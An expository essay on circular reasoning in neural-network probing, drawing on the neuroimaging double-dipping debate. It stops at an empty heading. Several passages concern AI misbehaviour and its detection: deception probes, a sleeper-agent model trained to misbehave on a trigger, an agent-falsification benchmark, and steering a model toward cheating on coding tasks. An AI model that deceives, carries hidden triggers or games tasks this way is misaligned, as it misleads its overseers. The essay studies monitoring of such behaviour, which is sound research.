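# Circular analysis in interpretability: when a probe finds a concept that training supervised

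## Background: probes, training objectives and three ways a result can be circular

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned by examining the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. A standard tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict a concept (a verb's tense, the truth of a sentence, the state of a game board) from those internal numbers. If the probe predicts well, that is some evidence that the network represents the concept. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the method to neuroscience, where researchers were training classifiers on brain recordings by 2003. A probing result is circular when an earlier choice in training the network or preparing the data guaranteed or inflated the result.

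### A navigation network and its probe

Suppose a team trains a network to steer a robot through a building to its charging dock. The network takes in a camera image, passes it through a stack of layers and outputs a steering command. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the robot steers.

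Training goes slowly, so the team adds a second loss. At every step the network must also predict whether the dock, its goal, is within two metres, and it incurs a penalty when it gets this wrong. The team now minimises

$$L = L_{\text{steer}} + \lambda L_{\text{near}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. $L_{\text{near}}$ is an auxiliary loss, and the whole sum, including the near/far labels that the team took from a floor plan, is the training objective. The robot is invented but the practice is common. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) describes an agent whose training combined its main reinforcement-learning task with weighted auxiliary losses for predicting depth and for detecting when its path had closed a loop.

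Months later a researcher who has only the finished network records the activations $h$ of a middle layer on a few thousand images, marks each image near or far, and fits a linear probe to most of them:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and an offset $b$, and converts the total into a probability. Its accuracy on held-out images is close to perfect, and the researcher reports that the network has "discovered" goal proximity.

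Many papers report AUROC alongside accuracy or instead of it. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random near image above a random far one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the offending runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

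The team could also have trained the robot on steering alone and added the near/far labels later by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Either way, the training objective included the labels, so goal proximity is a supervised concept. Someone who downloads the final weights can't easily tell that it was supervised.

### Decodable, emergent, used

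The researcher's word "discovered" conflates three claims about the concept. The concept is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from activations on new data. It is *emergent* if the network learned to represent it without any labels for it in training. It is *used* if changing its representation changes what the network does. The probe's score is direct evidence only for the first claim.

Even a claim that a concept is decodable needs a baseline, because a probe can succeed without the network having learned the concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with random, untrained weights, and others in which a flexible probe memorised arbitrary labels. Neuroscientists have a related worry, which Ivanova and colleagues call "decoding from the retina": a powerful enough classifier could identify objects from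 retinal activity, though nobody thinks the retina recognises objects. This is one reason researchers favour linear probes, which succeed only if the concept is already represented in a form that a weighted sum of activations can pick out.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input already predicts the concept, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. If the charging dock is bright orange, a count of orange pixels may predict nearness quite well, and a probe that only matches the count reveals very little about the network. Garg tested the idea on small networks that pool the results of noisy studies. When the data shifted, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. As a share of the distance from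 floor to ceiling, the score changed little, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in $R^2$ alone did not show that the representation was damaged.

Emergence is a claim about the network's history. Two robots could yield identical probe scores, one because $L_{\text{near}}$ built the concept in and the other because steering alone required it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an unusually clean case of the second sort. They trained tiny language models on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject, its attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. The models never received a truth label. Still, a model that can tell from the first pair whether the sequence is reliable will predict the last token better. When there are very many possible attributes,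 the saving in loss approaches

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which peaks at one bit when half the sequences are true. The models first memorised the facts and then, over a longer stretch of training, came to separate true from false along a line that a linear probe could find.

As for use, Belinkov points out that the network and the probe come from two separate rounds of training, and that the second ignores the network's original task. The probe would score just as well if every later layer ignored what it reads. To test use, a researcher has to interfere. One method removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction,

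$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

and checks whether behaviour changes, for instance whether the robot still slows down near the dock. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, add a warning about negative results: if behaviour stays the same, the network may simply hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

A probe can recover a concept that the training task gave the encoder no reason to use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense. For one encoder, probe accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary text. Chance was 50%.

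The authors then asked where the information had come from. Their encoders started from pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for each word that an earlier model had learned from a large body of text. When they replaced these with random starting values and used the full training set, the same encoder's tense score dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. Most of the probe's above-chance accuracy had therefore come from the embeddings' earlier training, which a reader would not have counted as part of the task.

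### Three kinds of circularity

A probing result can be circular in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

1. *Circularity from the objective:* a probe succeeds because training built the concept in. The researcher "discovers" goal proximity in a robot whose makers penalised it for failing to predict goal proximity.
2. *Circularity from the labels:* a probe succeeds because of how researchers made or labelled its examples. If every near image happens to show the glow of the dock's lamp, a probe for brightness will pass as a probe for nearness.
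3. *Circularity from selection:* a result looks strong because someone picked it for looking strong in the same data. The researcher tries a thousand units of the network on one set of images and reports the best unit's accuracy on that set.

Selection is the best known of these. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, calls it by its usual name, "double dipping", and describes it as using the same data twice, first to characterise the variables and then to draw inferences from them. Brain-imaging researchers had to reform their methods because of it.

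The error comes from selecting on noise. Suppose none of the thousand units carries any information about nearness, so each unit's answer on each of a hundred images is a coin flip. A typical unit gets about 50 right, give or take 5, but the luckiest of the thousand will get about 65. On a hundred new images, that unit falls back to about 50. Held-out testing is a good habit because it exposes this error.

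Held-out testing does not rule out circularity from the training objective. The robot's probe will work on new images and for another laboratory, because minimising $L_{\text{near}}$ does make nearness readable, under conditions that can be stated exactly. We can conclude from this that the concept is there, but not that the network arrived at it by itself. More data of the same kind cannot support the second conclusion, because the missing fact is in the training record. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a closely related problem in brain research, where analyses present existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that it affected more than three thousand studies in a decade.

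Circularity from the labels falls between the other two kinds. The brightness probe scores just as well on any number of new images collected in the same way, but not when the lamp is off.

Some researchers design their tests to avoid this problem. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) fine-tuned language models with an added penalty that applied whenever the middle layers favoured a wrong answer. A readout of those layers would look better almost by construction, so Deng moved the middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model produced. By that measure, the tendency to favour wrong answers shrank by 67–70%, which is more informative than an improvement on the quantity the penalty had targeted.

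### Truth, deception and emotion

The reasoning used to claim that a robot has a sense of distance also supports claims that language models have an internal sense of truth, a detectable state of deception, or emotions. The claims about language models are likely to matter more, because people want to rely on them when deciding whether to trust a system.

Truth is the strongest candidate for an emergent concept, because language models get most of their training from predicting text that carries no true/false labels. But developers then train the assistant to be honest, among other things, so we cannot tell from a probe on the finished model which stage produced the concept. Such probes also detect something narrower than "truth" suggests. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found them reliable mainly for recalled facts. They became unreliable when judging a statement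 required working out intermediate results, and they shifted when the prompt asked the model to assess correctness. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, one of them on truth, against a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. For the stronger claim that a model has beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats accuracy as insufficient and lists the model's use of the representation as a separate criterion.

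The danger is more practical when the concept is deception. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues probed a "sleeper agent", a language model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in its input. A simple linear detector, built from the difference between a few contrasting prompts, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. The detector clearly works for that model, but the result is much weaker evidence about a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it, because the sleeper agent's training had created the difference that the detector found.

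The probe's own examples also matter. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, more than the training data or the choice of layer. Different probes detected different properties, all labelled "deception".

The emotion results are harder to classify. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. Pushing the activations along the "desperate" direction raised the rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks from about 5% at one end of the range they tried to about 70% at the other, which is good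 evidence that the model uses this direction.

To study where the concepts came from, the researchers applied the same directions to the model before its assistant training. The two patterns of activation correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones, so the earlier training probably supplied most of the structure. It is debatable whether that makes the concepts emergent. Nobody labelled the text for emotion, but the model was trained to predict words such as "furious" and "calm", which are close to being labels.

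Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object on different grounds in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* They think the directions are better described as semantic representations of emotion concepts than as emotional states, because nothing in the model reorganises attention or motivation the way fear does in an animal. The method gives their reading some support, because directions averaged from stories about desperate characters seem to represent the idea of desperation. Both sides can accept that the steering experiments show this idea affects what the model does.

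## Double dipping in neuroimaging and the reforms it led to

Brain-imaging researchers have debated circularity from selection since at least 2006. The debate peaked in 2009, when two papers showed how often published studies had selected part of the data because it showed an effect and then measured the effect in that same part. Some of the rules that came out of the debate also apply to probing neural networks.

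### Voxels and regions of interest

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small boxes called voxels, each a few millimetres across, and reads each one every two or three seconds. In a typical experiment, a volunteer alternates between two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at objects, and the researchers test every voxel for a difference in activity. They call this comparison a contrast.

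A region of interest is a group of voxels that researchers select to study, usually by averaging over them. Anatomy is enough to define some regions, such as the amygdala, but not most of the cortex, where areas with the same function sit in slightly different places in different people. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare the problem to finding the Gulf Stream, which shifts, so a sailor has to measure the water temperature instead of relying on latitude and longitude. Similarly, researchers find each volunteer's face area by looking for voxels that respond to faces.

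Using the same readings both to select a voxel and as evidence about it biases the result. Saxe and colleagues describe a practice they call "voxel-sniffing", in which a researcher predicts that a region will respond more to task A than to task B, searches nearby for the voxel with the largest difference in that direction, and presents that voxel's response as the result. Noise that happens to favour A makes a voxel more likely to be chosen, and the same noise inflates the reported difference.

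### A survey and two demonstrations

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. It found at least one non-independent selective analysis, in which the same data shaped both the choice of voxels and the result, in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to judge.

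The team counted any paper with at least one flawed analysis, even if the paper's main claim rested on something else, and could not tell how large each distortion was. The 42% figure therefore does not show how many papers reached false conclusions. The team never published the list of papers. According to Begley's *Brain scan update*, Kriegeskorte said that they wanted to educate rather than accuse, and that they gave a percentage only because the editors and one reviewer insisted.

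The paper also demonstrates the error's effect using data from an earlier experiment, in which volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, revealed the object's category and the volunteer's task. They used all the scanning runs to select every voxel whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. Then they trained a linear classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It decoded both category and task with over 90% accuracy.

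The classifier never trained on the runs that tested it, but the team had used those runs to choose the voxels. When they replaced the brain data with random numbers, they got equivalent results. They then repeated the analysis, choosing the voxels without the test runs. Accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The original analysis had therefore exaggerated a real category effect and produced a false task effect.

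A short calculation shows how selection creates agreement between two halves of pure noise. Let $d_1$ be the difference between two conditions at one voxel in the odd runs and $d_2$ the difference in the even runs, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their product averages zero. A test on all the data depends on the sum $s = d_1 + d_2$, and among voxels with a given sum the product averages

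$$E[d_1 d_2 \mid s] = \frac{s^2 - 2}{4}$$

A voxel passes the 0.001 threshold when $s^2$ exceeds about 21.7, so the product averages more than 4.9 among selected voxels. The two halves now agree on which condition produces the larger response in each voxel, so a classifier trained on one half will do well on the other.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that selecting voxels is a crude form of training. A linear classifier gives each voxel a weight, and selection gives each voxel a weight of 0 or 1. Everyone understood the rule against testing a classifier on its own training data, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no neuroscience paper that had broken it. But researchers who selected voxels using all the data, including the test data, were breaking the same rule without noticing.

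Their other demonstration used a region that really was active. They simulated a brain volume of 30 by 30 by 20 voxels with four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels responded equally to A and B and not at all to C or D. The team located the region with the contrast A − D, using a threshold that properly corrected for the number of voxels tested, and then compared A with B inside the region they had found. Although the true difference was zero, the comparison was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, against an average of 5 for a valid test, and at the 0.01 level in 9, against an average of 1.

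The selected region was roughly right, but a voxel at its edge was more likely to be included if noise had raised its response to A. Noise in the response to B had no comparable effect. A strict selection threshold can therefore still leave the later measurement biased.

### The policy

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed an order in which researchers should consider their options:

1. *Analyse everything.* Test the whole brain volume and correct for the number of tests. With no selection, selection can't bias anything.
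2. *Prove independence.* If a closer look at some voxels is necessary, show that the selection criterion and the final statistic are independent when there is no true effect. A region drawn from anatomy alone passes easily. After such a proof, researchers should use all the data for the final test.
3. *Split the data.* Without a proof, select on one part and test on another. In cross-validation, where each part takes a turn as the test set, researchers must repeat the selection in every fold, using only that fold's training data.
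4. *Model the selection.* Simulate how selection distorts the result, and correct for it. In 2009 nobody had developed the methods for this.
5. *Mark the result as circular.* As a last resort, and only for results that don't carry the paper's conclusions, flag each biased comparison in the figure itself.

How one splits the data also matters. Noise in fMRI drifts slowly, so successive images share much of it, and putting alternate images into different halves would leave the halves statistically dependent. The team recommends assigning each scanning run entirely to one half.

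Researchers often tried to prove independence by a shortcut that fails. They selected voxels by one contrast and tested another whose weights were orthogonal to it. Suppose they select voxels with a large total response, A + B, and then test the difference, A − B. The weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose products sum to zero, so the two contrasts seem unrelated. But the estimates also depend on how much data each condition has. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ measurements, and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each,

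$$\text{Cov}(\hat A + \hat B,\ \hat A - \hat B) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A} - \frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

This is zero only if the conditions have equal amounts of data. If A has twice as much, the estimate for B is noisier, so a voxel with a large total is more likely to owe it to a lucky B, and A − B comes out too low. For ordinary least-squares analysis the general condition is

$$c_{\text{select}}^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}c_{\text{test}} = 0$$

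where the $c$ vectors hold the contrast weights and $X$, the design matrix, records which condition was on at each moment. Even this assumes that noise at one moment is independent of noise at the next, and in fMRI it isn't.

The team checked this with 200,000 random time courses, keeping the 1% with the largest A + B. Selection biased A − B only when the design was unbalanced or the noise was not independent. Even a design that looks harmless can fail. For example, researchers might show faces, places, faces and objects in a repeating cycle, select voxels that respond to pictures in general, and then compare faces with the rest.

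### The dispute over functional localisers

Orthogonality had already come up in a dispute over functional localisers, one of the standard ways to split the data. These are short separate scans used only to find a region, such as the face area, so that the main experiment can measure it with fresh data. In *A critique of functional localisers* (2006), Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues argued that such scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of the brain. They preferred factorial designs, which combine every level of one factor with every level of another. An experimenter might show faces and objects, each attended in some trials and ignored in others, then find the region by comparing faces with objects and test the effect of attention there, all in one data set.

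Saxe and colleagues replied that this leaves the localising effect without an unbiased estimate, and that researchers often want one. Their example is a scene-responsive region that Epstein and Kanwisher discovered by comparing scenes with faces and objects. Epstein and Kanwisher then ran a new experiment on the same region with furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture rearranged at random. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, which suggested that it was responding to spatial layout. The sizes of these responses could be compared fairly because the voxels had been selected using data from the earlier experiment.

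In *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, Friston and Henson (2006) answered that nobody would use an effect to constrain its own search, and that a separate localiser wastes data which a joint analysis could use. They added that a region found during one task may behave differently during another, which an experiment with a separate localiser can't detect. They were too confident about the statistics, writing that orthogonal effects are independent because the sum of two independent numbers is independent of their difference. The covariance above shows that this requires the two numbers to have equal variances. Their recommendation is sound when the design is balanced and the noise is well-behaved, and a researcher who follows it has to check both.

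Friston and Henson also raised an objection that fresh data can't answer, which is that studying "the functional selectivity of functionally selective voxels" is tautological. If researchers define a region by its stronger response to faces, it will respond more strongly to faces in the next scan too, and reporting this adds little. Saxe and colleagues could fairly reply that they used localisers to ask new questions about a region, as with the empty rooms. Still, the objection shows that a measurement can be free of selection bias and tell us nothing new.

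### Inflated correlations

The other paper of 2009 began with numbers that looked too good. Studies of emotion and personality were reporting correlations of 0.88 or even 0.96 between a volunteer's brain activity and a questionnaire score. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that such values should be very rare, because noise in either measure weakens the correlation one can expect to observe:

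$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated, and it limits how strongly two measures can be expected to correlate. Vul et al. (2009) assumed a reliability of 0.8 for a good questionnaire and 0.7 for fMRI, and calculated that the expected correlation between the two could be no higher than 0.74, even if the underlying traits matched perfectly.

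Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had computed them. Of the 53 teams that replied, 28 had correlated the score with activity at each voxel separately, kept the voxels where the correlation was high, and reported the correlation in just those voxels. When Vul and colleagues ran this procedure on simulated experiments with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, it produced very high correlations with convincing scatterplots. They also used it to compare ten days of temperature readings from Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks. They kept the best matches and obtained a correlation of −0.87.

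The article had circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and it drew several published replies. Lazar's *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion"* (2009) identified the problem as selection bias, which was neither new nor peculiar to fMRI. Nichols and Poline's *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"* (2009) argued that the case was overstated and objected to the call for researchers to correct their published results. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager's *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) was the sharpest reply. It argued that the studies had made one valid inference, by testing the whole brain for regions with a reliable correlation, and that the reported values merely described what the test had found.

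By the time Vul, Harris and colleagues published *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations”* (2009), nobody was disputing that the correlations were inflated, but researchers disagreed about whether the inflation mattered. Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search of the brain is enough to show that a correlation exists. But they found researchers using the inflated numbers to estimate how strong the correlations were. One article had claimed that activity in a brain region explained 74% of the variance in people's awareness of their own bodies, against 16% for a personality questionnaire. This was an unfair comparison because only the brain measure had been selected for its high correlation.

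The size of the inflation was harder to determine. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56 when it was estimated from independent data, reducing the variance explained from 66% to 31%. Yarkoni attributed more of the inflation to small samples. The survey gives this some support, since large correlations came mostly from small studies whether or not the analysis was independent. The two explanations are compatible, because small samples make correlations noisier and selection then favors those that noise has inflated.

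A year later five researchers from different sides of the dispute, including Nichols and Vul, each answered the same fourteen questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size and that inference from them is never acceptable. They disagreed about whether a paper may print such estimates, even with a warning. All five opposed discouraging exploration, but they wanted researchers to label it as exploration and confirm the findings on independent data.

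They also had to define "independent", which depends on the claim. Separate scanning runs from the same people are enough for a conclusion about the volunteers in the study, but a conclusion about people in general must be tested on data from different people.

### The dead salmon

Popular accounts often mention double dipping alongside a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, gave it a task about other people's mental states, and found "active" voxels. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that these voxels appeared because the analysis ran a great many tests without correcting for their number. Standard corrections removed all the active voxels.

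The salmon's voxels were false positives in a search. In double dipping, the researcher also measures the voxels found by a search again with the same data and treats the result as new evidence. Correcting for multiple tests fixes the salmon error but not double dipping, as the simulation with a properly corrected region showed. Independent data would have revealed both errors, because the salmon's voxels would have responded again only by chance.

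The two errors often occurred together. According to Saxe and colleagues, 49% of 1,705 imaging articles in one database had reported only uncorrected p-values for brain locations. The corrections that articles did report could also be wrong. Vul and colleagues examined a popular rule that accepted any cluster of ten neighbouring voxels if each passed p < 0.005. With the image settings of one well-known study, simulated noise produced such a cluster almost every time, and a safe minimum cluster size would have been 41 voxels.

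### Whether practice improved

Ten years on, Button (2019) asked in *Double dipping revisited* whether double dipping in fMRI had ended. Her pessimistic answer was no, and her optimistic one was "not yet". Far more shared data had become available, so researchers could choose regions using other people's scans. Samples had grown, but the average fMRI study in 2015 still had only 19 participants, and splitting so small a group in two greatly reduces statistical power. Most teams therefore kept their sample whole and relied on anatomy or localisers.

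Vul and colleagues had been less concerned about the drawbacks of splitting the data, since they proposed dividing each person's scanning runs into two halves and keeping everyone in both. That makes each person's measurement noisier by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ but leaves the number of people unchanged. However, a new sample better supports a claim about people in general.

Button adds that splitting the data is not enough. A researcher who tries several selection rules and reports the one that worked has let the test data influence the selection, even if each rule looks independent. The best protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data, but few fMRI researchers had adopted it. From 2013 to March 2019, the Open Science Framework, a public registry, received 102 registrations that mentioned fMRI, while 26,068 fMRI articles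 appeared. Eye-tracking research had 328 registrations for 5,029 articles, a rate more than 16 times as high.

Button did not repeat the 2008 survey, so we can't tell from these indirect figures whether the 42% has fallen. In the same year as Button, Makin and Orban de Xivry still counted circular analysis among the mistakes that keep appearing in journals. It seems safest to conclude that the field now knows how to avoid the error and has built much of what it needs to do so, but there is little evidence that most researchers do avoid it.

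### What carries over to trained networks

The neuroimaging remedies for circularity caused by selection apply to neural networks almost unchanged. If a researcher picks the best of a thousand units or forty layers, that choice is part of training the probe and needs data separate from the test data. This is true even if the network's weights are untrained.

Some of these practical difficulties are smaller for neural networks. A network usually returns the same activations for the same input, so there is no equivalent of scanner noise, and chance affects the results mainly through the choice of examples. New examples are also easier to get than new volunteers, but the two sets of examples must be independent. Successive frames from the navigation robot's camera are nearly identical, much as successive brain images share noise, so each drive through the building should go entirely into one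 set or the other. Testing on new images is like doing another run with the same person. It supports a claim about this robot's network, but a claim about what such networks generally learn requires several separately trained ones.

These reforms don't address circularity that comes from the training objective, because splitting the data removes only what doesn't repeat across the splits. Kriegeskorte and colleagues state that two data sets can share the subject, the experiment and the true effects and still be independent, as long as their noise is independent. The robot's representation of nearness is a true effect in this sense, so a study of it could follow the whole policy without showing where the representation came from.

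The complaint that localiser studies are tautological is closer to this problem than anything in the literature on double dipping, but the face area already responded preferentially to faces before researchers studied it. A closer parallel would be a laboratory that spends a month teaching volunteers to sort invented shapes into two arbitrary classes, then scans them, chooses voxels on half of the runs, decodes the class of each shape from the other half, and reports that the human brain encodes these two classes.

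Even flawless decoding, replicated by a new laboratory with volunteers trained the same way, would be good evidence only that training had left a trace in that part of the brain. That is a legitimate finding about learning, but it is no evidence that people divide such shapes this way without instruction. Any reviewer would see the problem, because the methods section would describe the month of training. A network may come without a record of its training, but researchers who have the training code can train it again without the labels, which nobody can do with a volunteer.

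## How a training loss makes a concept readable

Adding near/far labels to the navigation robot's objective made nearness readable from its activations. A short proof shows why, and its assumptions determine which probing results it calls into question. The proof also covers some unlabelled concepts, because anything closely correlated with nearness becomes readable too.

### The head is already a probe

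Let $h(x)$ be the activations of one layer for an input $x$, and let $y$ be the concept's label. An auxiliary loss needs a head $g$, a small extra part of the network that turns $h(x)$ into a prediction of $y$. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,E\big[\ell(g(h(x)),\,y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ penalises wrong predictions. The robot's head is linear and has exactly the same form as the researcher's probe. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of all linear probes on this layer, and $R(p)$ for the error rate of a probe $p$ on some distribution of images. Since $g$ is a member of $\mathcal{P}$,

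$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} R(p) \le R(g)$$

If the head is right on 97% of new images, some linear probe on the same layer is right on at least 97% of them. A probe fitted to a few thousand examples may be slightly less accurate than the best one, but more examples narrow the gap. The result still holds if the developers delete the head before they release the network, because the researcher only has to find the deleted weights again or find better ones.

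*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) describes training on several tasks at once as a kind of supervised probing that may change the model. An ordinary probe leaves the activations fixed, whereas an auxiliary loss changes them so that its head can predict the concept from them.

A network can learn something about a concept even without labels for it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. Networks that were also trained on labels for ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, predicted those concepts with an average root-mean-square error of about 0.53. The best linear probe on a network trained only on the overall grade had an error of 0.68, and its predictions correlated with the radiologists' scores at 0.72. Radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade,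 so a network trained only on the grade can lower its loss by learning something about them. The 0.53 alone would not show how much the concept labels had reduced the error.

### Where the guarantee weakens

A nonlinear head guarantees success only for probes that are as flexible as the head. Suppose $y$ is 1 when exactly one of two activations is positive. A head with a hidden layer can compute this perfectly, while a linear probe on the same two activations may do no better than chance. A similar problem arises when the head reads layer 10 and the researcher probes layer 5. Layers 6 to 10 and the head together make a good probe of layer 5, but a linear probe can't compute the same function.

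With a small $\lambda$ the inequality still holds, but the head may be poor, and then the inequality guarantees little. It is hard to judge from a paper whether $\lambda$ was small. Koh and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.01$ gave badly aligned concepts on the X-rays, where they settled on 1. On a second task, identifying bird species from photographs, they chose 0.01 and got a concept error of only 3%. The number of concepts may explain part of the difference. Their objective adds up a separate loss for each concept, so a weight of 0.01 totals 1.12 across the 112 bird attributes but only 0.1 across the ten X-ray concepts. The two tasks also used different kinds of loss, so their weights are on different scales.

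When the distribution changes, the best probe for the new images still does at least as well on them as the head does. But the head's accuracy on the new images isn't known in advance, and a probe fitted to the old images may fail differently from the head. Koh and colleagues tested such a change by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then reassigning the backgrounds for testing. Concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% on the ordinary photographs. The difference doesn't measure the effect of the shift alone, because these networks were also trained on altered images.

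### What the head's accuracy implies for earlier layers

For layers before the head there is a weaker guarantee, about information. Let $Y$ be a label with $K$ possible values and $\varepsilon$ the head's error rate. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $h$:

$$H(Y \mid h) \le H_b(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\log_2(K-1)$$

Here $H_b(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$. To see why this holds, suppose someone knows the head's answer and wants the true label. They must first learn whether the head was right, which takes at most $H_b(\varepsilon)$ bits on average. In the fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases where it was wrong, they must also learn which of the other $K-1$ labels is correct. Knowing $h$ is at least as good as knowing the answer, because the network computes the answer from $h$.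 The same is true of any earlier layer through which all of the head's input passes.

For the robot, $K$ is 2, so the last term is zero. A head with 3% error leaves at most 0.19 bits of uncertainty, out of one bit if near and far images are equally common. For 200 equally common bird species and the 19.9% error rate of one of Koh and colleagues' networks, the limit is about 2.2 bits out of 7.6.

These numbers provide almost no evidence about what training did. The bound also applies to the raw pixels, because the input is an earlier layer and no later layer can contain more information about $Y$ than the input does. If the head is 97% accurate, the camera images contained enough information about $Y$ for that accuracy before training began. An untrained network may pass most of that information along.

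Training changes how easily a simple probe can read information that the input already contains. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied a network that receives the list of moves in a game of Othello. The moves determine the board exactly, whether or not the network is trained, but a linear probe on the network with random weights got more than a quarter of the squares wrong.

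### Neural collapse

An ordinary classifier also has a head, namely its final linear layer, and the labels of its main task make its classes readable in the layer below. In this case researchers know much more about the resulting geometry. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) followed classifiers that continued to train after they had stopped making errors on their training examples. Four things happened together:

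- The activations for examples of one class moved towards that class's average, until little variation within the class remained.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
- The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The classifier's decisions came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest average.

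The angle follows from the symmetry. If $K$ vectors of equal length $r$ add up to zero and every pair meets at the same angle $\theta$, then the squared length of their sum gives

$$0 = Kr^2 + K(K-1)\,r^2\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With three classes the averages point 120 degrees apart, and with ten classes about 96 degrees apart.

Collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the characteristics of collapse begin to appear before training error reaches zero and gradually strengthen afterwards. Collapse is also defined on the training examples. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) makes explicit that researchers compute the class averages from the training data, so new images need not cluster as tightly.

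The loss produces compact, well-separated clusters in a classifier's last layer for any set of labels the network learns, whether they are "cat", "dog" and "truck" or arbitrary labels it has memorised. At full collapse, the cat cluster is exactly as far from dog as from truck, so the distances don't reflect the similarity between cats and dogs. Training on these labels can also make other concepts harder to read. If all cats end up at nearly the same point, a probe has little variation left for distinguishing a sleeping cat from a running one, although earlier layers may still separate them well.

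### Concepts that nobody labelled

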